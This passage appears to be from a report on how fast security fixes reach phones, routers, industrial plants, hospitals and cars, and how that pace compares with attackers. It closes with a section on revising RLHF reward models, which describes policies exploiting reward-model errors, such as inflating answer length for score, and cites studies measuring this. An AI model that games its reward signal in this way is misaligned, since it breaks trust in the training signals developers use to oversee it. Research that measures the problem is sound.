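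Both medians leave out fixes that hadn't arrived. Including the kernel versions that still lacked a fix raises the 21.5-day median to at least 71.4 days. The Pixel figure comes from only eight cases, each one flaw on one model. In nine further cases, the phone was still vulnerable when the study ended, after a median of 154 days. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but all eight completed cases took more than 60 days.

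Google maintains these kernel versions and also makes the phones, so it controls most of this delay. The delay seems to come from how Google organizes the code. It keeps a main version of each Android kernel, which gets fixes regularly, and splits off dated copies for phones, which each get only selected fixes. A phone can therefore receive a kernel update and still lack a fix that Google added to the main version months before. For one flaw, a corrected copy was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 still used an older copy on 15 September. It had received three firmware releases in the meantime, two of which updated the kernel.

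Only three of the 17 flaws had appeared in an Android bulletin. Shehada and Qian suggest that a fix nobody has marked as urgent waits until the phone moves to a newer copy of the kernel. Fixes for publicized flaws reached phones somewhat faster, in a median of 96 days from the first corrected kernel release, compared with 161 for the others. This compares only three cases with five, so the evidence is weak.

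### A database fix that took 339 days

Android includes SQLite, a small open-source database program. In June 2025 SQLite's developers fixed a flaw that Google later listed for Android as CVE-2025-48595. Divested's *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (2026) gives the date of each step in the fix's distribution.

| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite's developers fix the flaw | 27 June 2025 | |
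| They release the fix for the older version that Android uses | 24 July 2025 | 27 |
| Google has given the fix to phone makers | 25 September 2025 | 63 |
| Google lists the fix in its public bulletin | 1 June 2026 | 249 |

The September date is when GrapheneOS, an independent, security-focused version of Android, shipped the fix. Most other users had to wait until at least June 2026, and then for their phone's maker to release the update. By then, Google believed the flaw "may be under limited, targeted exploitation", according to Help Net Security's *Google fixes actively exploited Android vulnerability (CVE-2025-48595)* (2026).

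GrapheneOS (2026) objects to news reports that called the flaw a zero-day, because phone makers had been free to ship the fix for eight months. It blames Google for adding the fix to the partners' release two months late, and the long embargo for leading makers to think they can take two to six months to ship a fix. It would limit the embargo to 48 hours.

GrapheneOS has an interest in making other versions of Android look slow, and it supports only a few phone models, which makes testing easier. A large maker could hardly test a fix on dozens of models in two days. Still, the embargo made little sense for this flaw, because anyone could already read the fix in SQLite's public code. Keeping it out of the bulletin mainly hid the problem from phone owners.

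### Google's quarterly bulletins

In 2025, Google lengthened the wait for many fixes in the hope that more phone makers would keep up. Since August 2015, it had published a monthly bulletin of the fixes that were ready. Android Enterprise's *Change in cadence of Android Security Bulletins* (2025) announced that full bulletins would now appear only in March, June, September and December. In the other months, Google would publish fixes only for urgent flaws, such as those that attackers were already using. Google's *Android Security Bulletin—July 2025* (2025) was the first to contain no patches, and the September bulletin contained 119.

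By the T/2 formula, a non-urgent fix now waits about 46 days on average for the next full bulletin, up from about 15. Phone makers have fewer fixes to add and test in most months, and they may ship a fix before Google lists it. The change therefore helps owners whose phone maker can manage quarterly updates but couldn't manage monthly ones, and it hurts owners whose maker used to ship every fix monthly and now waits for the full bulletin. No one seems to have measured which group is larger.

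Phone makers also see the fixes several months ahead instead of one. Android Authority reports that tens of thousands of engineers at dozens of companies can read the private bulletins, so an attacker might obtain one. GrapheneOS assumes that skilled attackers do obtain them. Neither source cites an actual leak.

Google doesn't appear to have kept to the quarterly plan. The volunteer-run *Android Security Patch Levels* lists 180 flaws in the September 2026 bulletin, 25 in October and 215 in November. November isn't one of the four months for full bulletins, and Google didn't mark any of that month's flaws as under attack. Arghire (2026) also reported the large November total in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*. Google's July and August bulletins had given no details of individual flaws. Google may have since gone back to monthly bulletins, or it may have too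 many fixes to hold them for a quarter.

GrapheneOS had shipped 77 of November's 215 fixes by 21 October, so at least a third were ready for a phone maker that wanted to ship early.

### The parts that Google can update

Google can update some parts of Android without going through the phone maker. Under a program called Project Mainline, it has turned these parts into modules that it can update through Google Play, like apps. The modules include code for media playback, Wi-Fi and some telephone functions. This works on some phones with Android 10 or later.

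Of the 215 flaws in the November 2026 bulletin, Google could fix 17 this way, or about 8%. One of the 17 was a critical flaw that let an attacker run code on the phone without the owner doing anything, so the count understates the benefit. But these modules don't include the kernel or the chip makers' drivers, so owners still depend on the phone maker for many of the most serious fixes.

Independent versions of Android have lost some access to fixes. Android Authority reported that Google had stopped publishing source code for the monthly security updates, which left most independent projects unable to ship them. Since 2026 Google has published Android's source code only in the second and fourth quarters of each year.

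### Home routers

A router maker often buys a chip with a ready-made software kit, builds its firmware (the software inside the device) from that kit, and sells the router. The maker earns nothing from later updates, and the owner rarely looks at the router while the internet works. Some internet providers remotely update the routers they supply, so their customers, much like users of a hosted service, don't have to install updates themselves. A router bought in a shop may have nobody maintaining it.

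In 2020, the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE examined the latest firmware for 127 home routers from seven makers. For 46 of them, the maker had released no security update in the previous year. Even among the recently updated routers, many still contained flaws that the makers of their components had fixed long before.

*AutoFirm* (2024) examined 6,901 firmware images for internet-connected devices and found that manufacturers rarely updated outdated libraries, which are packages of ready-made code, and that vulnerable libraries stayed in the firmware for several years. An owner who installs every update can therefore still be running code with known flaws. Someone has to take the firmware apart to find these libraries, because the date of a router's last update doesn't show which versions it contains.

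Even when updates exist, many owners don't install them. In a 2024 survey by the British comparison site Broadband Genie, 89% of respondents said they had never updated their router's firmware. Some of those routers presumably updated themselves, so the share that had never received an update must have been lower.

The owner also has little reason to notice an attack, because criminals and spies mostly want a router so that they can send traffic through it or use it to attack someone else. They collect many such devices into a botnet, a network of compromised machines under one controller. The Mirai botnet grew to about 600,000 devices in 2016, mainly cameras and routers, and its attack on the company Dyn made many well-known websites unreachable for hours. Mirai got in by trying factory passwords that owners had never changed. An update could have forced owners to choose new passwords, but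 many of the devices had no practical way to get one.

Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, later used a botnet of hundreds of American home and small-office routers to hide its attacks on US infrastructure. Most were Cisco and Netgear models that their makers no longer updated. With a court's permission, the FBI remotely deleted the malware from the routers, in an operation the US Justice Department announced in January 2024. The FBI also blocked the malware from returning, but the block lasted only until the owner restarted the router, which could then be infected again because its flaws had not been fixed.

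Business routers and firewalls usually have an administrator and a maker that still issues patches, but their owners can also be slow to install them. The telecoms company Verizon found that organizations fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in such equipment that attackers had exploited during the year. The median time to fix them was 32 days, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*. In Verizon's 2026 report, routers, switches, firewalls and remote-access equipment featured in 5% of breaches, up from 1.5% the year before. Eclypsium (2026), which sells protection for this equipment, points out that part of the rise came from a change in how Verizon classified cases.

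### Plants that can't stop for an update

Water works and chemical plants use small computers called controllers to open valves, run pumps and keep temperatures within limits. Updating a controller usually means stopping the equipment it runs. Some plants run day and night for a year or more between planned shutdowns, and a refinery may run for several years. If a plant shuts down every two years and installs updates only then, an update waits a year on average.

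The plant's owner also can't install a patch as soon as it is released. Many control systems run on ordinary Windows computers, but the company that supplied the system has to test Microsoft's patches with its own software first. An owner who installs a patch without the supplier's approval may lose the supplier's support. If a controller protects people, for example by shutting down a boiler before the pressure gets too high, engineers may need to repeat safety tests after any change to its software. The equipment also stays in use after support for its software ends. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a typical life of 10 to 15 years for industrial components, compared with 3 to 5 for office computers.

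The rule that Beattie and colleagues proposed for timing patches suggests that waiting can be the right decision. Suppose an extra shutdown costs a plant $500,000, a break-in would cost $20 million, and a flaw in its controller adds one chance in 10,000 of a break-in each day. Each day of waiting then has an expected cost of $2,000, so the owner does better to wait if the next planned shutdown is less than 250 days away. If the controller is exposed to the internet and the risk is ten times higher, the limit falls to 25 days. These numbers are invented. Real owners know the cost of a shutdown far better than the chance of an attack, which probably makes them wait too long, because the uncertain cost is easier to dismiss.

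Many owners of industrial devices are slow to install corrections. In *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) tracked more than 100,000 industrial devices visible on the internet. Fewer than 30% had moved to a corrected version 60 days after a flaw was announced. If patching continued at the same rate, correcting half of the devices would take at least 117 days. These devices most needed prompt patching because any attacker could reach them. But owners who leave a controller open to the internet may be less careful than others, so the result may not hold for better-protected plants.

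Some flaws have no patch to install. The security company SynSaber reviewed 670 flaws in industrial products that CISA had announced in the first half of 2023. For 34% of them, the maker offered no patch or other remedy. Some of the products were too old for support, and in others the flaw was part of the design. Many older controllers obey any correctly formed command without checking who sent it. Fixing a programming error in such a controller does little good, because an attacker who can reach it can simply send it commands.

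For this reason Dragos, an industrial security company, sorts flaws into those that owners should fix now, those that can wait for the next shutdown and those they may never need to fix. It usually puts only a few percent in the first group. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so this advice suits its business, but the reasoning holds for any controller that an attacker could operate without exploiting a flaw.

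### The 35-day rule for power utilities

North American power utilities have a legal duty to deal with patches, and people often describe it as a requirement to patch within 35 days. The rule, known as CIP-007, doesn't go that far. It requires a utility to do the following for control systems that could have a medium or high impact on the grid:

1. At least once every 35 days, check the patches released since the last check and decide which ones apply to its systems.
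2. Within 35 days of completing that check, install each applicable patch, write a dated plan for reducing the risk from the flaw, or revise an existing plan.
3. Carry out the plan within the time stated in it, unless a senior manager approves a change or an extension.

If a patch comes out just after a check, the utility can take almost 35 days to assess it and another 35 to act, or about 70 in total. Even then, it can write a plan for handling the risk instead of installing the patch, and the rule doesn't limit how long the plan can last. A utility can therefore comply while leaving a flaw unpatched for years, as long as it follows the plan.

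The rule does make it hard for a utility to ignore a patch without anyone noticing. That kind of unnoticed neglect is the main problem with home routers. The rule also leaves the installation date to people who know when the equipment can safely stop. It provides good evidence that a utility has considered a patch, but much weaker evidence that the patch is installed.

### Protection without a patch

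The most common substitute is segmentation, in which an owner divides the network so that office computers can't reach the controllers directly, and puts a firewall at each permitted connection. Some plants use one-way links that send readings out but physically can't carry commands in. Owners can also set computers to run only approved programs, or turn off functions that the plant doesn't use. In the example above, segmentation that cut the daily risk to a tenth would extend the reasonable wait from 250 days to 2,500.

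These measures reduce the chance that an attacker reaches the flaw, but the flaw remains for anyone who gets past them. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and came to light in 2010, entered isolated networks on USB sticks. Malware can also enter such networks through engineers' laptops and suppliers' remote connections.

The firewall at the boundary can also be the weak point. In December 2025, attackers broke into about 30 wind and solar farms in Poland. According to CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, they got in through internet-facing devices that served as both firewall and remote-access gateway and didn't require multi-factor authentication. The attackers damaged equipment and cut the farms' communication with the grid operator, though power generation continued. Owners who rely on segmentation therefore have to update the boundary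 devices quickly, even if they don't update the controllers. They can usually do so because updating a firewall doesn't require stopping a turbine.

### Hospital equipment

Hospitals have some of the same reasons to wait. A pump or scanner may be in use on a patient, and staff generally can't change its software without the maker's approval. Staff may also have trouble finding the device, because portable equipment moves from ward to ward. In 2022 the security company Palo Alto Networks published an analysis of more than 200,000 infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and fluids, on the networks of hospitals and other health organizations. About 52% were vulnerable to two flaws that had been public since 2019.

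Medical device makers have sometimes blamed the approval process for their delays in supplying patches, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it usually doesn't need to review a change that only improves a device's security. Since March 2023, US law has required companies seeking approval for a new internet-capable device to show the FDA how they will supply patches, including urgent ones outside the normal schedule. The law doesn't require hospitals to install the patches, and it doesn't cover devices approved earlier, which hospitals may keep for many years.

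Updating even the ordinary computers in a health service can involve many people. Dissanayake, Jayatilaka and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Automation in Software Security Patch Management*, interviewed 17 people who handled patching for a state health service in Australia. They worked in ten teams across the health service and the two IT companies it had hired to patch its operating systems and related programs.

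### Cars, by post and over the air

In July 2015 the researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet while a journalist was driving it. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles three days after the journalist's story appeared. It had a fix but couldn't send it to the cars, so it mailed owners USB sticks, which they had to plug into the dashboard themselves. Owners could also download the software or visit a dealer. Security specialists complained that the company was teaching people to trust USB sticks that came in the post.

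The mobile network Sprint protected the cars sooner by blocking the route the attack had taken through its network, and owners didn't have to do anything. Like the filters that hosting companies use for websites, Sprint's filter left the flaw itself in the cars.

In 2016 researchers at the Chinese company Tencent showed that they could apply a Tesla's brakes remotely. Tesla could already update its cars wirelessly, and it began sending out a fix within ten days of their report. Drivers still had to agree to the installation and leave the car parked while it ran, but they did not have to wait for the fix to arrive by mail. The comparison slightly favors Tesla, because the company built both the cars and the update system and had far fewer cars to fix.

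Over-the-air updates can also break the devices that receive them, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers. In November 2023 the carmaker Rivian released an update with the wrong security certificates, which disabled the main screens of some vehicles, and it had to stop the rollout. Under a UN regulation that the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, carmakers must have a controlled process for software updates and ensure that updates don't endanger the people in the car. The regulation sets no deadline for fixing a flaw.

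### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act gives the manufacturer responsibility for updates to most products with software in them, including phones and routers. It became law in December 2024, but most of its duties don't apply until 11 December 2027. From then on, a manufacturer that sells a new product in the EU will have to

- fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates free of charge, with an exception for some custom-made business products;
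- where applicable, install security updates automatically by default, while letting users postpone them or opt out;
- support the product for at least five years, unless people can be expected to use it for less time;
- keep each security update available for at least ten years after its release, or until support ends if that is later.

As of December 2026, the main duty in force for manufacturers is reporting, which began on 11 September. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must warn the authorities within 24 hours and give more details within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy, and it must inform affected users. The duty covers products already on sale as well as new ones. It should make attacks harder to conceal, but it doesn't yet require manufacturers to release a patch.

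According to the act's introductory text, the automatic-update requirement isn't meant for equipment in industrial settings, where an update at the wrong moment could interfere with operations. Medical devices and cars come under separate EU laws. The act also leaves gaps for home routers. Many people will keep using a router after its five years of support, and owners of older models sold before December 2027 get no right to updates.

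A separate EU rule, which arose from efforts to reduce electronic waste, has applied to phones since June 2025. A maker that provides operating-system updates must keep them available for free for at least five years after it stops selling a model. It must deliver security updates within four months of the underlying Android update's release. The rule applies to makers "if they provide" updates, which some may read as allowing them to provide none.

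Since April 2024, Britain has required makers of connected consumer products to state how long they will issue security updates. The law sets no minimum period, so a maker can comply by stating a very short one.

In the United States, a measure meant to protect home networks nearly stopped updates for many routers. On 23 March 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added consumer routers made abroad to its list of equipment that it considers a threat to national security. *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Consumer-Grade Routers to Covered List* (2026) explains that new models can no longer get the FCC authorization they need unless the government grants an exception. A rule that the FCC had tightened a few months earlier also barred makers from changing listed equipment that it had already authorized, and security updates counted as changes. It would have become unlawful to patch routers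 that millions of people could still lawfully use.

The FCC waived that part of the rule on the same day, until March 2027. *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026), issued on 8 May, extended the waiver until at least 1 January 2029 and expanded it to cover updates that change a router enough that the maker must first submit test results to the FCC. FCC staff plan to recommend that the commission consider making the waiver permanent. The waiver permits updates but does not require them, so owners of routers that makers no longer support still have no fix to install.

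## Whether faster updates have kept ahead of attackers

A security update protects people only if it is installed before an attack reaches them. Automatic updates got fixes onto browsers and Windows computers sooner, but attackers also got faster over the same years. Whether defenders are now ahead depends on the software and on which attacks and machines one counts.

### Google and Microsoft compared with other suppliers

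The best evidence that fast updating helped defenders comes from *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a 2021 report by the research company Cyentia and the security firm Kenna. It drew on records of more than 6 billion vulnerabilities on 13 million machines and other systems at nearly 500 organizations, counting each occurrence of a flaw separately. The organizations fixed half of their Google and Microsoft vulnerabilities within about 22 days. Fixing half took roughly 900 days for Linux and for SAP, whose business software handles tasks such as accounting and orders.

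Cyentia also compared the pace of fixing and exploitation over 24 months. Fixing was ahead in every month for Google and Microsoft, but in only 3 months for Siemens and WordPress. Exploitation rates were fairly similar across suppliers, so the difference came mainly from how fast customers patched.

Automatic updating explains some of that difference, but probably not most of it. In Nappa and colleagues' study, silent updates only cut the median from 41 days to 27. If the effect was similar at Cyentia's organizations, Google and Microsoft products would have taken about 33 days without automatic updates, still far less than 900.

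The machines also do different jobs, so some take longer to patch. A company can restart an office laptop at lunchtime, but an SAP system may need weeks of testing and a planned shutdown. Many companies turn off automatic updates even on Windows and distribute patches themselves, so the 22 days are partly due to Microsoft's predictable schedule and good management tools. WordPress has installed minor security releases of its main program automatically since 2013, but it was still among the worst performers.

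### When an exploit appears, few machines have the patch

Nappa and colleagues also measured what share of vulnerable machines had the patch when an exploit for the flaw came out. The median was at most 14%. The true share may be lower, because an exploit can circulate before a database or an antivirus company records it.

At the reported 45-day half-life, 14% of machines are patched after about 10 days. At Cyentia's 22-day half-life, 27% would be. Few programs on company networks achieve the 10-day half-life needed to patch half the machines in that time.

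This is consistent with Cyentia's result. The 14% figure is for the day an exploit appears, and attackers then need time to reach their targets, if they try at all. Cyentia found signs of real attacks for only 3.7% of the vulnerabilities published since 2017. Defenders can therefore be far behind on the first day and still fix most machines before anyone attacks them.

### Companies fell behind in 2025

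More recent figures are less encouraging. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers incidents from October 2024 to November 2025, exploiting a vulnerability was for the first time the most common way for attackers to get in. It started 31% of breaches, compared with 13% for stolen or misused passwords and other credentials.

Verizon also measured how organizations dealt with the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have already used. CyberScoop reports that the 2025 figures come from more than 13,000 organizations and that the measured time starts when an organization detects the flaw. The table also includes the number of flaws per organization, from IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

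| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws the median organization had to fix | 11 | 16 |
| Share of listed flaws fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to fix a flaw fully | 32 days | 43 days |

Both 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 come to about four flaws. The calculation is rough because it applies an overall percentage to a median organization, but it suggests that companies finished fixing about as many flaws as before and fell behind because there were more to fix. Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, gave a similar explanation. "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore," he said, urging companies to limit what attackers can reach, for example by dividing up their networks.

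One of Verizon's data suppliers, the security company Qualys, found a steadier pace. Mitchell (2026), in *Qualys data shows vulnerability backlog widening sharply*, reports that cases in Qualys's records grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, while the median time from detection to fix stayed at nine days. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, whereas Verizon seems to measure the time until the organization has dealt with the flaw everywhere. The two measures can therefore differ for the same company, which may patch most of its computers in nine days and spend another month on the last few.

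Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) shows that some systems stay unpatched for months. In 2025, 85% of vulnerable systems were still unpatched when CISA listed a flaw, 63% a week later, 33% after three weeks and 12% after 90 days. Those figures imply a half-life of about 16 days for the first three weeks and about 47 days after that. In 2022, the share still unpatched after a week was lower, at 56%. Qualys, which sells patching automation, concludes that manual patching has reached its limit and that companies need to automate. The figures are consistent with that, but a shortage of staff could produce the same pattern.

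These results are limited evidence about automatic updates. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) found the highest share of unpatched systems among development tools, followed by virtualization software, which runs several virtual computers on one machine, and remote-management programs. Companies usually have to update all three themselves. But the catalog also lists flaws in Windows and Chrome, and Verizon's overall figures don't separate these out, so patching may have worsened for automatically updated software too.

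### How the average time to exploit became negative

Time to exploit is the time from a patch's release to the first known attack, and it is negative if the attack came first. Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, has published averages for several years. The table combines figures from Duo's *Time-to-Exploit* and two Help Net Security articles, *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* and *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

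| Period | Mean time to exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, interprets the latest figure as showing that exploitation is "routinely occurring before a patch is even released". That may be true, but a negative mean doesn't establish it. For example, if attackers first exploited eight flaws 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 14, 20 and 29 days after the patch, and two others 60 and 100 days before it, the mean would be −7 days even though eight of the ten attacks came after the patch. The median would be 6 days.

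Mandiant's data contain many more zero-days than this example. Zero-days made up 97 of the 138 exploited flaws it studied from 2023, or 70%. But its mean is just as sensitive to a few extreme cases. In the 2021–22 data, seven of the 246 flaws still had no patch, and Mandiant stopped counting their days at the end of the year. Without that cutoff, the mean would have been 20 days instead of 32.

Very late attacks raise the average. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020), a Mandiant study of 60 flaws, describes some that attackers first exploited in 2019, many years after the patch. A flaw patched in 2010 and first exploited nine years later would add about 55 days to an average over 60 flaws. Mandiant's 2023 analysis covered only flaws disclosed that year, so it could not include such cases. If the 63-day average included them, part of the fall since then comes from Mandiant changing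 which flaws it counted.

The mean is also biased against recent years, because one calculated in early 2026 can't include an attack that first exploits a 2025 flaw in, say, 2028.

Still, attackers seem to have become faster. Zero-days made up 58% of the exploited flaws in the 2018–19 study, 62% in 2021–22 and 70% in 2023. Attackers took more than six months after the patch to first exploit 23 of the n-days from 2021–22, but they exploited nearly all of the 2023 n-days in the sample within six months.

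Other companies' figures also fell, though from very different levels. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* reports that the security company Flashpoint put the average at 745 days in 2018 and 44 days in 2025, and classed more than 80% of exploited flaws as n-days. Mandiant's figure for the same year is −7, so the two companies must be counting different sets of flaws or attacks. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures the time until CISA lists a flaw as exploited, which fell from a mean of 61 days to 28.5 and from a median of 8.5 days to 5. The shared downward trend is more trustworthy than any individual number.

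### Which attacks a faster update can prevent

Qualys's data roughly indicate how many attacks come too early for faster deployment to prevent. The company examined 52 well-documented exploited flaws and found that for 88% of them, or about 46, the average organization took longer to patch than attackers took to begin. Attackers had exploited 26 of the 52 before the flaw became public and another three on the same day. Even very fast patching could therefore have come before the first attack for only about 17 of the 46. Qualys warns that the sample may lean toward high-profile flaws, which would probably raise the share of zero-days.

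Counting only the first attack understates the value of updates, because attackers keep exploiting zero-days after the patch is released. At least two groups exploited the 2025 SharePoint flaw before Microsoft had fixed it, and three more started after the patches came out, according to Help Net Security. Several suspected Chinese espionage groups also began exploiting a zero-day in SAP's NetWeaver only after SAP had patched it. Companies that installed these patches promptly avoided the later attacks, but Mandiant's statistics count both flaws as zero-days.

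Software makers often keep the first phase short by patching quickly. Duo reports that they patched 101 of 153 zero-days from 2021 and 2022 within a week of the first known attack. For those 101 flaws, customers who took a month to install the patch lengthened their own exposure much more than the maker did.

Cyentia found that when exploit code came out before a patch, attacks began an average of 98 days earlier, and organizations took 63 days to fix the flaw instead of 53. Some researchers who publish early argue that it pushes everyone to act faster, but Cyentia found no sign of this. The findings suggest that early publication mostly helps attackers, though they don't prove that it slowed the fixes. Researchers may publish early because a maker is ignoring them, and such a maker's products may be slow to patch anyway.

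### What waiting a month costs

*Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022) used a database of more than 350 campaigns run between 2008 and 2020 by 86 groups of spies and other well-funded attackers. Most of the campaigns that exploited software flaws used ones that were already public, which suggests that patching can help even against the attackers with the best access to zero-days.

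The study then tested update policies against the history of five common products on Windows: Microsoft Office, Adobe's Acrobat Reader, Air and Flash Player, and the Java Runtime Environment. For each policy, it worked out whether a company would have had a vulnerable version when a campaign began. The odds of a break-in were 4.9 times higher for a company that waited a month before installing each update than for one that installed it at once, and 9.1 times higher for a company that waited three months.

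Odds are not probabilities, so a company that waits a month isn't 4.9 times as likely to suffer a break-in. If an immediate updater has a 20% chance of being vulnerable to an attack, its odds are 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 4.9 gives a chance of about 55%, and multiplying them by 9.1 gives about 69%.

A company that updated immediately was still vulnerable to between 14% and 33% of the attacks. Faster deployment cannot reduce this share, and the true figure may be higher because skilled attackers who use zero-days are less likely to appear in public reports. The study also assumes that attackers would behave the same however quickly companies updated. If every company had updated immediately, some of these groups would presumably have bought or found more zero-days.

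Di Tizio and colleagues found that a company could install only the versions that fixed publicly known vulnerabilities, which were 12% of all updates, without significantly changing its odds of being compromised compared with a company that installed every version after the same kind of delay. This policy makes sense for a company that has to test each update, but it would save much less work in 2026, when far more updates contain security fixes.

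### AI speeds up both sides

AI had a limited effect on the 2025 figures. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Verizon found that attackers used AI widely, but mostly to build tools for well-known techniques. Fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware cases involved uncommon techniques. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers blamed the rise in exploitation more on patching backlogs than on AI, though they expected newer models to make exploitation worse.

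In 2026 AI began to affect both how people find flaws and how they write exploits. IT Brew reports that Google identified the first criminal it believed had developed and used a zero-day exploit with AI's help. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that AI is cutting the time attackers need from months to hours.

The number of published flaws has also jumped, and not only in Chrome. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 10,492 reviewed security advisories for open-source software on GitHub between January and 23 September 2026, compared with between 3,376 and 3,693 in each of the three previous years. The daily rate was about four times as high, and the rise was spread over many projects.

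AI agents left visible traces in the fixes for hundreds of these flaws, but the warnings didn't reach users any faster. GitHub took an average of 22 days to review advisories whose fixes involved an agent, compared with about 19 days for others from the same months, though the difference was too small to be conclusive. Automated tools such as Dependabot rely on reviewed advisories to warn developers.

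When a software maker's AI finds a flaw before an attacker does, the fix avoids the losses from private exploitation (C_priv in Rescorla's model). But AI also helps attackers turn the published fix into an exploit, so the gain depends on how soon machines get the fix.

The table uses the half-life formula to calculate the share of machines still unpatched on the day an exploit appears, which shows who loses most when exploits arrive sooner. The four-day half-life is a rough estimate from Duebendorfer and Frei's finding that 97% of active Chrome users had updated after three weeks. The other two half-lives are Cyentia's.

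| Half-life | Exploit after 30 days | After 10 days | After 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 days | 0.6% | 18% | 84% |
| 22 days | 39% | 73% | 97% |
| 900 days | 98% | 99% | 99.9% |

When exploits arrive sooner, the fastest updaters lose most of their lead, while software that takes years to patch is hardly worse off because nearly all of it was exposed anyway. To have only 18% of machines unpatched when an exploit arrives after one day, a browser maker would have to halve the number of unpatched machines about every ten hours, and people would have to restart their browsers several times sooner after an update than they did in 2009.

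### Where defenders gained and lost ground

Browsers show the clearest improvement. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days in 2025, and fewer than 10% of them were in browsers, well down from 2021 and 2022. They credit measures that make browsers harder to exploit, but add that attackers may be hiding better. Automatic updates can't directly explain a drop in zero-days, but they make an exploit less valuable by shortening the time it stays useful after the fix.

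Windows computers also improved, at least until 2020, when Cyentia's data end. Verizon's latest figures stop in November 2025 and don't show Windows separately, so it is unclear whether the improvement has lasted through monthly releases with more than a thousand fixes. Automatic installation handles a large batch much better than an administrator who tests each patch, so home users have probably kept more of the benefit than companies.

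Defenders are doing worse than before against attackers on the servers and network equipment that companies run themselves. Products made for companies accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days in 2025, the highest share Charrier and colleagues have recorded, and about half of those were in security and networking products. Many of these devices can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders, so the true number is probably higher. Charrier and colleagues also report that the time between an n-day's disclosure and its widespread use by several groups is shrinking. In an extreme example from Qualys, attackers began exploiting a flaw in Cisco's IOS XE, the operating system on many of the company's routers and switches, 30 days before the flaw became public. Organizations then took an average of 263 days to fix it.

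## How developers revise reward models

Software makers revise a program when someone finds a flaw in it. AI developers have a further reason to revise a reward model, because even one that starts out accurate becomes less reliable as they train another model against it. How soon it needs revising depends on how much they train with it.

### The training loop

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers call the model in training the policy, to distinguish it from the reward model that scores it. The developer works through these steps:

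1. Collect comparisons. The policy writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. Fit the reward model to those choices, so that it tends to score the preferred answer higher.
3. Train the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly.
4. Have the trained policy write new answers, and ask people to compare those.
5. Refit the reward model with the new comparisons, and return to step 3.

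In steps 2 and 5, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the following quantity, called the loss, as small as possible on average:

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

Here r is the score the reward model gives an answer, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. If both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on this difference, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

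Even a newly trained reward model is an imperfect proxy for human judgment. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on training its chat models of that name, reports that the company collected more than 1.4 million comparisons between answers. Meta's reward model for helpfulness matched annotators' choices 81% of the time when they thought one answer was significantly better, but only 55% of the time, little better than chance, when they could hardly tell the two apart.

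### Why an old reward model becomes unreliable

A reward model learns from comparisons of answers that an earlier version of the policy wrote. Suppose the longer answers were usually better, so the reward model learned to favor length. This does little harm at first, but training then makes the policy's answers longer than any in the comparisons, and at some point the extra length stops helping while the score keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give this example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. At OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, they had seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

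Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran into the same problem in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons in half and fitted a separate reward model to each half. They then trained a policy against one of the reward models and scored its answers with both. The two scores stayed close until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other one, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that reward model. Bai and colleagues thought the reward models were weakest on high-scoring answers because the comparisons contained too few of them.

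In an experiment with image generators, *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) measured how well a fixed scoring model's rankings agreed with those of an outside panel. Agreement fell from 0.76 to 0.18 over the training run, where 1 means perfect agreement.

A policy doesn't always learn to exploit its judge. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) followed an AI judge through 100 training steps and checked its scores against an answer key the judge had no access to. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy, so the policy never found a way to get more credit than it deserved. But the run was short and the policy was small. The questions also had right or wrong answers, and a judge of helpfulness or good writing is probably easier to fool.

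### How far training can go before a revision

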